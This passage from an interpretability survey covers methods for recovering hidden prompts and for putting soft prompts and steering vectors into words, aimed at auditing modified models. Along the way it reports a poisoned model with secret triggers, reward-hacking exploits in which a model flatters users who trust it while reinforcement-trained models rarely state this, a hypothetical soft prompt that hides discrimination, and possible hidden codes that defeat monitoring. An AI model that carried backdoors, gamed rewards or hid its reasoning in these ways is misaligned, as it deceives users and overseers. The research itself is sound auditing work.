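2. Keep the token whose activation matches within a small tolerance. Injectivity means that only one token matches exactly.
3. For the next position, put the recovered tokens in front of each candidate and compare again.
4. Repeat until the last position.

Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the hidden prompt is "ab". At the first position, SipIt compares the recorded activation with those for "a", "b" and "c", and finds that "a" matches. At the second, it tries "aa", "ab" and "ac", and finds that "ab" matches. This takes at most six comparisons, whereas checking every two-token prompt could take nine.

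Recovering a prompt of T tokens one token at a time takes at most T × |V| comparisons, where |V| is the vocabulary size, while searching over whole prompts takes up to |V|ᵀ. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million comparisons, even though there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

SipIt uses gradients to try promising tokens first, which usually makes it much faster than this limit. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, averaging 28 seconds each, compared with 65 minutes when it tried tokens in random order. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary. Słowikowski and Majewski ran the published code on 100 other GPT-2 Small prompts and also recovered all of them.

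Their own variant is slower and less accurate, but it shows how to detect a failed recovery without knowing the true prompt. They feed the recovered tokens back into the model and add up the differences between the resulting activations and the recorded ones. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the total was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for exact ones.

The theorem implies that the last activation alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt efficiently from that activation. A trained inverter can try, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes one, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to write the original prompt from activations inserted into its input. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) presents four attacks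 on activations from deep layers, including some that don't need the model's weights. The attacks recovered text close in meaning to the input even after the researchers added enough noise to make the model's answers noticeably worse.

### When there was no prompt

All these methods look for the text that the model received. A fine-tuned or steered model received only the user's question x, so a perfect inverter would return x. The auditor already knows x, and x alone doesn't produce the new behaviour in the base model. When Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on steered activations, it found no match even for the first token. Taking the nearest token at each position mostly gave back the original question, which the model answered as it does without steering.

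An inverter that works from outputs could fail differently. Suppose a fine-tune makes a model answer everything in German, and someone asks it in English for the capital of France. An inverter trained on the base model would probably return the same question in German, because German answers usually follow German questions. That question would account for this one answer, but it isn't a general instruction, such as "answer in German", that could be added to other questions. To recover the instruction, the inverter would have to combine answers to many different questions and identify what the questions don't account for. Output2Prompt combines many answers, but they all come from the same hidden prompt.

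Skapars and colleagues applied an inverter, SODA, to a model whose training data had been poisoned so that secret trigger phrases set off harmful outputs. SODA recovered six of the triggers exactly. The triggers work because of the poisoning, so they probably would not make an unpoisoned model behave the same way. No published experiment appears to have applied a base model's inverter to the outputs of a narrow fine-tune and then tested the recovered text as a prompt for the base model.

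If there is no original prompt to compare it with, the only way to find out whether such a text is an equivalent prompt is to run it, including on questions the inverter has not seen. The German question about France would reproduce the answer it came from, but adding it to a question about the weather would not reliably produce a German weather report.

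## Searching for a prompt that matches the modified model

To recover a general instruction, a search can test each candidate prompt on many of the modified model's answers at once. It samples an answer y from the modified model M' for each of many inputs x, then looks for the text p that minimises

L(p) = average of −ln M(y | p, x).

This search minimises the same loss as fine-tuning, but changes the prompt instead of the weights. With enough samples, L(p) equals the KL divergence from the modified model M' to the prompted base model, plus the entropy of the answers from M'. That entropy doesn't depend on p, so the prompt with the lowest loss makes the base model behave most like M' on those inputs.

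If the modified model is the base model with a hidden prompt, no other text can have a lower expected loss than that prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues from activations to output probabilities, which implies the best prompt is almost surely unique. However, a fine-tuned or steered model may not match any prompt exactly.

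Their main experiment is a hard test for any search method. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal, asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and collected 10,000 replies. The replies contain only numbers, yet fine-tuning another copy of the model on them can give it the same preference, an effect called subliminal learning. They then searched for a system prompt that made these numbers likely, and checked whether that prompt also changed the model's favourite animal. They used four animals and ran each search method five times per animal.

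### Searching over tokens with gradients

A gradient shows how the loss changes when a vector moves slightly, but a prompt can only change by whole tokens. GCG, a method first built for attacking chatbots, uses the gradient with respect to the token embeddings to choose promising single-token replacements at each step. It then measures the loss for each replacement and keeps the best.

PEZ, short for "Hard Prompts Made Easy", keeps a continuous vector P for each position and rounds it to the nearest token embedding, Proj(P), whenever it runs the model. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, give its update as

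P ← P − α ∇L(Proj(P)),

where α is the step size. Suppose embeddings had one dimension, with one token at 0 and another at 1, and P starts at 0.2. If the gradient at the first token is −1 and α is 0.2, P moves to 0.4, which still rounds to the first token, and then to 0.6, which rounds to the second. Small steps can add up this way, but the method doesn't always find a useful prompt. When Patel and colleagues tried it on yes-or-no reading questions with T5-small, accuracy stayed at 38%, the same as with no prompt, while a soft prompt reached 62%.

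These searches typically produce unreadable strings. One GCG prompt for the cat data began "-as fungal NK Willow school". On average, GCG's prompts made the number lists more likely than Qwen's default system prompt did, but the model named the target animal in only 7% of its answers, compared with 5% under the default prompt. The match on number lists was partial and didn't extend to questions about animals.

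### Letting a language model write the prompt

A language model can propose readable instructions instead, as in APE, OPRO and GEPA. The objective can be the loss above or any other score. In each round of GEPA, the model being prompted answers some examples. A second model, the optimiser, then reads the examples, answers and scores, and proposes a better system prompt. GEPA keeps the best prompts and repeats the process. An agent can also write instructions by comparing two models directly.

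Prompt searches typically fail by producing generic advice. On the cat data, OPRO produced a prompt that began "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver." This describes the visible task fairly well, but OPRO's prompts made the numbers less likely on average than an empty prompt did. The optimiser can only propose prompts it can infer from the examples, and the numbers contain no readable sign of an animal. When Hu, Koyejo and Potts used answers that openly reflected the hidden instruction, several of the standard search methods recovered related prompts.

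Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, applied GEPA to behaviour that is easier to see. They built three tasks with flawed reward functions that a model can learn to exploit through reinforcement learning (training to maximise a reward). In one task, simulated users bring dubious ideas to the model, and the reward favours agreeing with users whose records show they trust AI advice. GEPA produced a prompt instructing the model to check the user's history, then confirm the suspicions of trusting users and debunk those of sceptics. Models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned this distinction in their written reasoning.

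Giving the optimiser answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning improved the prompts, but in two of the three tasks no prompt earned as much reward as the trained model. GEPA also maximises reward rather than similarity to the trained model, so its prompt may describe a different way of earning the reward from the one the trained model uses. In a few cases, a prompt still induced some of an exploit after a language model had deleted the main description of it, so the most explicit sentence does not necessarily account for the whole effect.

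### Soft prompts as a halfway house

A soft prompt avoids the difficulty of discrete steps. The search replaces p with a sequence of k vectors, z, and repeats the ordinary gradient step

z ← z − α ∇L(z)

while the model's weights stay fixed. The result often matches the behaviour well. It is also a more promising object to translate than a weight diff, because it occupies the place in the input where words normally go.

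The obvious translation is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can mislead. Their hypothesis is that for any target text t, some soft prompt performs a given task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length, and yet its nearest tokens spell out t. To find such prompts, they minimised

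task loss + γ × (squared distance between z and the embeddings of t, per token),

with γ usually set to 0.01. They tried this with GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks and 62 irrelevant texts, about half of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random passages from a large text collection.

For four of the five tasks, the nearest tokens matched the target text with an average F1 of at least 94%, while accuracy fell by no more than 2% relative to an unconstrained soft prompt. On the fifth, the average F1 was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%. One soft prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated the sentiment of film reviews as accurately as the average unconstrained prompt, although its nearest tokens read as a line of C++ code. Accuracy fell by about as much when the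 target text correctly described the task as when it was irrelevant.

This happens because rounding maps a whole region of vectors to the same token. The vectors in that region can have very different effects, because they enter the model before its first layer and every layer can act on their differences. The problem was worse in larger models. On one sentiment task, matching an arbitrary text lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% in the largest.

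Khashabi and colleagues searched for these prompts deliberately, and an ordinary soft prompt usually rounds to gibberish. But their result means that even when a soft prompt rounds to sensible text, that text is no evidence of what the prompt does. A developer could publish a soft prompt for ranking job applicants that rounds to a harmless instruction but still discriminates against a minority group.

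### Reading a soft prompt from the model's own processing

Instead of reading the vectors themselves, one can look at what the model makes of them. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, do this with a method called InSPEcT:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save its activations at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists descriptions of other tasks with their answer labels, followed by a row of x's, one for each vector in the soft prompt.
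3. Run the model on this second prompt, replacing the activations of the x's at a chosen layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If the activations represent a task, it should add a description of that task to the list.

Llama 2 7B Chat described a soft prompt trained on film reviews as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions generally became more accurate as the soft prompt got better at its task, though some were unclear, especially early in training.

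Ramati and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that a soft prompt had learned. They used SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI are misleadingly correlated with one label. They trained ten soft prompts on the dataset and changed InSPEcT's second prompt to ask which features the model used for each label. As training went on, the known shortcut words appeared more often in the answers, while common and randomly chosen words became slightly rarer.

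They then compared these answers with the model's predictions. If 65% of the examples containing "outside" truly have a certain label and the model assigns that label to 70% of them, its bias is 5 percentage points. On average, the model was biased towards the matching label when InSPEcT's output contained a shortcut word, and its bias was close to zero when the output didn't contain one. The difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹), but many data points came from successive stages of the same ten soft prompts, so they weren't independent.

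This is evidence that the text describes something real about the soft prompt, including a flaw that a plain task description would omit. But the text may not be equivalent to the soft prompt when used as a prompt itself. Ramati and colleagues note that their descriptions don't necessarily lead the model to give the explicit labels the soft prompt produces.

### Asking the model what it was told

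A simpler approach is to put the soft prompt in the input and ask the model what it means. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a project summary, reports that this fails with a standard soft prompt. The project used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. A soft prompt trained to make the model answer in Spanish should activate features related to Spanish, but it activated few features of any kind.

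The project solved this by training the soft prompt inside the sentence "Please §.", where § marks its position. The soft prompt then has to work where an ordinary word or phrase would normally go, which keeps the activations closer to those of normal language. It now activated features for Spanish, and when asked what it had been told, the model answered "Please respond in Spanish."

The project also trained a soft prompt to reproduce the effect of a steering vector that makes a model dramatic and literary. The model described the soft prompt in many ways, including "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and "the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", a name that appears to be invented. No single description captured the whole effect. The summary gives no success rates, so it's unclear how often the sentence frame works or which descriptions would reproduce the steering.

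Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) measured this for a similar method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and trained only its embedding, always in the frame "Give me a … answer." For each of seven traits, such as short, flattering or wrong answers, they then asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word with the model's explanation. The table shows how much of the difference between the model's normal answers and the training examples each version reproduced.

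| Trait | Trained word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions come from a questionnaire that Gemma answered and a stronger model, Gemini, summarised. Gemma's replies can themselves show the trait, so Gemini may partly have inferred it from their style. A poor description can also score highly, as the text for wrong answers shows. It was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters and to avoid coherent explanations. This made the answers even more wrong than the training examples, but it doesn't describe what those examples had in common, which is that they were deliberately incorrect.

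Some synonyms worked for no reason a person would guess. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened Gemini's replies.

### Checking each sentence against the data

SALVE, the method that Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed, combines a soft prompt with a direct search for the best text:

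1. Train 128 vectors in the position of the system prompt to minimise L.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, and sample 16 possible next sentences for each of the texts kept so far.
3. Put each extended text in the system prompt's place, without the vectors, and measure its loss on 256 examples.
4. Keep the four best texts and repeat from step 2, for up to 12 rounds. Return the text with the lowest loss.

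SALVE doesn't need a sentence frame like "Please §.", perhaps because it trains the vectors where the model normally receives instructions. The table compares it with other search methods on the number lists, with results averaged over the four animals. GBDA, another gradient method, optimises probabilities over tokens, and LARGO is the earlier soft-prompt method that SALVE builds on.

| Prompt | Loss on the numbers | Model names the animal | Text mentions the animal |
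|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.410 | 98% | by design |
| Empty | 0.523 | 4% | – |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |

For the cat data, SALVE's best text described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Only SALVE's prompts reliably changed the model's favourite animal, a bigger advantage over GBDA than the losses alone would suggest. SALVE closed about 76% of the gap in loss between the empty prompt and the original prompt, and GBDA closed about 63%.

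SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers steered the model towards an animal instead of prompting it. In about a third of those runs, it tried a text that named the animal but selected another text, often because a more generic one fitted the numbers better. A better search would not fix this, because the objective ranked the less informative text higher.

SALVE's text describes the model that wrote the answers, which may differ from a model trained on them. Fine-tuning two Llama models on such numbers barely changed their favourite animals, but SALVE still recovered the preference from the data. An auditor who wants to describe a modified model should sample answers from that model rather than rely on its training data.

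### Training a translator

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to turn soft prompts into text. They first trained a 20-vector soft prompt on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 635 language tasks, such as answering questions or judging whether an explanation is plausible. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model, using a rank-4 LoRA adapter, to read a soft prompt and produce the written instruction for its task. They trained this translator on 539 of the tasks, with ten paraphrases of each instruction, and kept the other 96 for testing.

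To test the translations as prompts, the researchers sampled ten for each soft prompt, chose the one that worked best on the task's training examples and ran it on new examples. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with the correct answer from 0 to 1. The soft prompts averaged about 0.70 and the translations 0.22, or 32% of the soft prompts' performance. InSPEcT's texts reached 13%. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, compared with 47% for InSPEcT. The translations also worked on GPT-4o mini, a model from a different company.

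The 32% figure understates how well the translator works. On the training tasks, the original instructions scored only 0.24, so even a perfect translation would probably have fallen far short of the soft prompts. Soft prompts likely score higher partly because they learn from hundreds of examples the exact form of the expected answers, which a short instruction doesn't specify.

A second version of the translator, trained on 4,950 of 5,500 artificial classification tasks, only had to list each task's five labels, and it recovered 80% of the labels on new tasks. Both versions learned from descriptions of the task, not of how the soft prompt solves it, so they would probably miss the kind of shortcut that InSPEcT found in SNLI. The general translator could also produce fluent but wrong descriptions. For example, it described a soft prompt for film reviews as one for spotting invitations and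 requests to retweet.

A written prompt's good score doesn't show that its content came from the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tests this with a model that finds objects in images. With a soft prompt active, the model described the target objects, and a summary of these descriptions became the written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 points on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 11.6 for GEPA. The same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so the soft prompt added only 0.3 points.

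### The price of readability

Penalising unlikely wording is one way to make a search produce readable text. Patel and colleagues added such a penalty to RLPrompt, which finds prompts by reinforcement learning, and tested it on a film-review task with a small GPT-2 model. They measured how unlikely the wording was by its perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the text well. A light penalty reduced accuracy from 81% to 71% for five-token prompts and from 78% to 69% for fifteen-token prompts. The resulting prompts, such as "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", contained more common words but still made no sense.

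Hu, Koyejo and Potts saw the same trade-off when they added fluency penalties to gradient searches. GCG's loss rose from 0.470 to 0.517 and GBDA's from 0.452 to 0.558, and none of the resulting texts named the animal. But SALVE's prompts were more fluent than any of these and had a lower loss, and the original prompt, an ordinary English paragraph, had the lowest loss. So in this experiment, readable text could match the behaviour, but the gradient searches didn't find it.

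That doesn't hold for modifications that didn't come from a prompt. Some of the loss may then remain however good the search is, because a single text can express less than a change to the weights. Hu, Koyejo and Potts suggest recovering several prompts, each for a different part of the data, but they haven't tested this.

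## Putting a steering vector into words

Prompt searches use only a steered model's answers. Someone who has the steering vector can also interpret it directly, with tools that range from a single matrix multiplication to language models trained to write about activations. These tools usually describe what the vector represents, and that description may not work as an instruction.

### Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary

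The simplest reader is the logit lens. It takes the matrix U that turns a model's final activation into next-token scores, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. For a steering vector v, it computes

Uv

and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose the rows for "und", "and" and "seven" are (0, 2), (0, −1) and (1, 0), and v is (0.5, 1). The scores are 2, −1 and 0.5, so the list starts with "und", which hints at German.

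These scores are also how much each token's score would rise if v were added to the last activation, ignoring a normalisation step before U. But steering vectors are usually added in a middle layer, and the later layers then transform them. A variant called the tuned lens first applies a learned correction to the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out that any such projection yields only a weighted list of tokens. For example, a list of German words could come from a vector for answering in German or from one for translating German text.

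### Asking the model what a vector means

Patchscopes and SelfIE produce whole phrases by using the model itself as the reader, much as InSPEcT does for soft prompts. They insert the vector into a prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder token, and let the model answer. In general, the inserted vector is f(h), where h is the vector to read and f is some simple map. SelfIE uses

f(h) = αh,

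so the only choice is the scale α.

In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) show that this choice matters a great deal, using a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to event-handling code. The table compares SelfIE with an adapter they trained, which the next part explains. To score a description, they had a model write matching texts and counted how many activated the feature.

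| Scale | SelfIE's description | Score | Trained adapter's description | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small hill or mound of earth | 0% | Event listener and callback definitions in code | 100% |
| 2 | A device that detects and reports an event | 17% | Code that defines a new event handler | 98% |
| 3 | A formal meeting or announcement | 3% | Code for an event-handling function | 100% |

Pepper and colleagues chose this example because the contrast is large. It shows why an untrained reader is hard to trust. The incorrect description, of a hill, is as fluent as a correct one, and the best scale differs from vector to vector.

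### Training on vectors with known labels

Pepper and colleagues keep the model frozen and train only the map f. The smallest useful version is f(h) = αh + b, where α is a learned number and b is a learned vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 4,097 parameters. A larger version, f(h) = Wh + b, replaces α with a learned matrix W.

One of their datasets contains vectors built almost the same way as steering vectors. For each of 49,637 Wikipedia article titles, they recorded an activation for the prompt "Tell me about [topic]", subtracted the average activation, and paired the difference with 15 to 20 descriptions of the topic. On topics held out from training, with six attempts per vector for each method, the larger adapter's description was closer to the right topic than to any other in 93.7% of cases, compared with 1.3% for SelfIE. When the prompt asked about "propagating gradients back through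 a neural network", four of five sampled descriptions named backpropagation, a word the prompt didn't contain.

Part of the adapter's effect doesn't depend on the vector. For sparse-autoencoder features, b alone accounted for about 85% of the improvement. When the vector is all zeros, the adapter still produces a generic description in the style of its training labels, so a well-formed description is not evidence that the reader used the vector.

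### LatentQA and Activation Oracles

A short label can't capture much of a complicated instruction. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, therefore trained a reader, a copy of the target model, to answer questions about the target's activations. They put an instruction, such as one to act like a pirate, before an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. Another model wrote questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, for example that the assistant will speak like a pirate. The reader received the target's activations followed by one of these questions, and learned to produce the answer.

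If the reader always received activations from the instruction, it could learn to copy the instruction's words. In some of the 16,732 training examples, it therefore received only activations from the user's question, which carry traces of the instruction because of attention. Pan and colleagues tested the reader on a model given a hidden system prompt to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. Using only activations from the user's messages, the reader identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which had the full conversation. With 25 easier personas, such as fictional characters and politicians, its lead over GPT-4 was 2.7 points.

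Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training. They combined the LatentQA data with yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the reader predicts the words before or after the place an activation came from. This gave about a million examples. An Activation Oracle takes one or more vectors and any question about them. In an early layer, it changes the activation h at each placeholder to

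h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

so that the added vector always has the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), the oracle adds (6, 8). If v is (6, 8), it adds exactly the same thing, so it can't tell a weak steering vector from a strong one in the same direction.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared these readers on texts of up to 64 tokens. Each reader received only the activation at the last token and answered one question about the text's gist and one about a detail. The table shows the average score, where 1 is perfect. AVPO, their own method, reconstructs the text and then has a separate model answer the questions from the reconstruction.

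| Reader | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| SelfIE | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| LatentQA | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| AVPO | 0.608 | 0.587 |

Training helps, but the best of these readers still gets a large share of the questions wrong. The test measures how much of a text a reader can recover from an activation, which is a different skill from naming the change a steering vector makes.

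### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and Activation Oracles need training examples with known answers, and nobody knows the full meaning of an arbitrary activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic avoid this problem by judging a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two models:

- The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. An activation h, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The verbalizer then writes a text z.
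- The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h, written AR(z).

Training aims to make the estimate as close as possible to the original. The loss is

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

taken over many activations and the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them. All activations are first rescaled to length one. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained,

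FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the mean has an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Training can't start from two plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word embedding and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore use a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

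The main training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation.
3. Run the reconstructor on every description and measure the squared error.
4. Update both models. The reconstructor takes an ordinary gradient step towards the true activations, and the verbalizer takes a reinforcement-learning step with the negative error as its reward.

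The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it chooses words one at a time, and a gradient can't pass through those choices. For the publicly released autoencoders, the update compares different descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. A KL penalty helps keep the wording readable.

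After this training, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. The descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation. Some gains were small, though. For example, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

### Editing a description to make a steering vector

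The reconstructor turns text into activations, so an edited description can also produce a steering vector. If z is the original description and z′ the edited one, the vector is

Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z).

Errors that the reconstructor makes on both texts cancel in the subtraction. Steering then changes the activation h to

h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally finished the couplet with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the autoencoder's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, and added the resulting vector at the line break only. When the vector was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common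 endings.

The steering worked only about half the time, and some verses were muddled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, matter most in another layer, or not survive reconstruction intact. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made that word more likely.

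A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt gave Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model usually answered with an even one. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the set-up is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

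*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used the same round trip to build a reusable vector. Vitenko trained an autoencoder for Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, and took descriptions from 35 places in one solution where the model was about to question its own work. Each description ended with a paragraph predicting the text to come. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a fixed sentence predicting that the solution would continue, then averaged the 35 resulting differences. Adding this average at paragraph breaks shortened answers to school maths problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, where checking matters more, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points.

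Text can therefore specify a steering vector that works on new inputs. But the text acts through a reconstructor trained for the purpose, so the base model might not behave the same way with that text in its prompt. Vitenko also didn't test whether a pair of hand-written texts would have produced an equally good vector without the verbalizer's descriptions.

### Invented details

All these readers can confabulate. When the Opus 4.6 verbalizer described text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the input, and more training didn't reduce it. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*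 (2026), a summary for a general audience, therefore recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming them with other methods.

A steering vector on its own has no neighbouring tokens to compare. A similar check would be to add it to activations from many unrelated texts and see what the descriptions have in common.

Rewarding a verbalizer directly for true claims can make it less likely to mention a steering vector. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a judge model compare each description with the text behind the activation, and rewarded the verbalizer for accuracy. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions had fewer errors mainly because they became vague. Restricting the reward to a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate without much added vagueness, but they mentioned injected steering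 vectors less often. A likely reason is that an injected concept doesn't appear in the text, so a verbalizer that learns to stay close to the text also learns to omit the concept that an auditor of a steered model is looking for.

### Whether descriptions add anything to the input

A reader could also answer correctly using only information from the model's input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests whether these readers reveal anything about a model's internal state beyond that. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B factual questions of a kind used to evaluate earlier readers, such as which currency a country uses. The LatentQA reader answered 64% correctly from activations, as did the same model given the original text and no activations. Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. Reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from the reconstruction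 worked about as well as LatentQA on most of the questions.

They then fine-tuned a model on facts about invented people, so that the facts existed only in its weights. When the facts matched what a name suggests, LatentQA named the country of origin in 72% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. With fictional countries and foods, every score was zero. In the reverse test, only the reader had learned the facts, and it still answered correctly in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the method and the type of fact. Guessing could explain some of this, since each type of fact had at most ten possible answers, but the target model can't have supplied the information.

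Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. Their Activation Oracles had never seen activations from the fine-tuned models, and the prompts contained only a name. The oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly on three open models, where an untrained reader answered about 5%, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore recovered some information from the weights. It may be hard to extract because the fine-tuned models learned it only weakly. They answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

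Bazzani and Mossing report a result that falls between the two positions. Qwen3-8B guessed an author's native language, an author's age group and a book's period more accurately from autoencoder descriptions than from the text itself, under almost all of 32 question wordings. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. The descriptions made information already in the text usable for the smaller model.

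This objection has less force for steering vectors. A vector added from outside isn't in the user's message, so a reader that names it can't have found the answer there. The reader may instead recover the prompts used to build the vector, which is what an auditor wants. The adapters of Pepper and colleagues may partly work this way, because their vectors come from prompts that name the topic. The reader could still fill in details from its own knowledge, for example by describing a lawyer when the vector is for a formal tone.

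### A successful round trip can use a false description

The training objective for autoencoders is also open to doubt. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while explaining it wrongly. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "gardening" where "cooking" would be right, and the reconstructor learned this convention. The verbalizer would earn the same reward as it would for the correct word, because "gardening" would help reconstruction just as much.

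Something like this can happen in practice. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes reconstructions that depend on the wording of a false claim. If the wording stops helping when an independent evaluator replaces the reconstructor, the paper calls it a private code between the reconstructor and the model that wrote the description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a conjecture about why training might not remove false claims. A reconstructor that responds smoothly to text will produce nearly the same activation when one claim in a long description changes from true to false, so the true version earns almost no extra reward. The paper's experiments cover only one trained autoencoder.

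The warm start also has a lasting influence. An autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B that began with deliberately false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that began with ordinary summaries. Only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims about the text were true, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, which may account for much of the reconstruction.

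Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely. But this doesn't rule out false descriptions, because the French word for gardening would work just as well in the example above. Their deletion test is more relevant, because removing true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the difference was too noisy to check individual claims. The edited rhyme and reward descriptions also steered the model in the direction their words suggest, which an arbitrary code would not do.

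### A steering vector is not an ordinary activation

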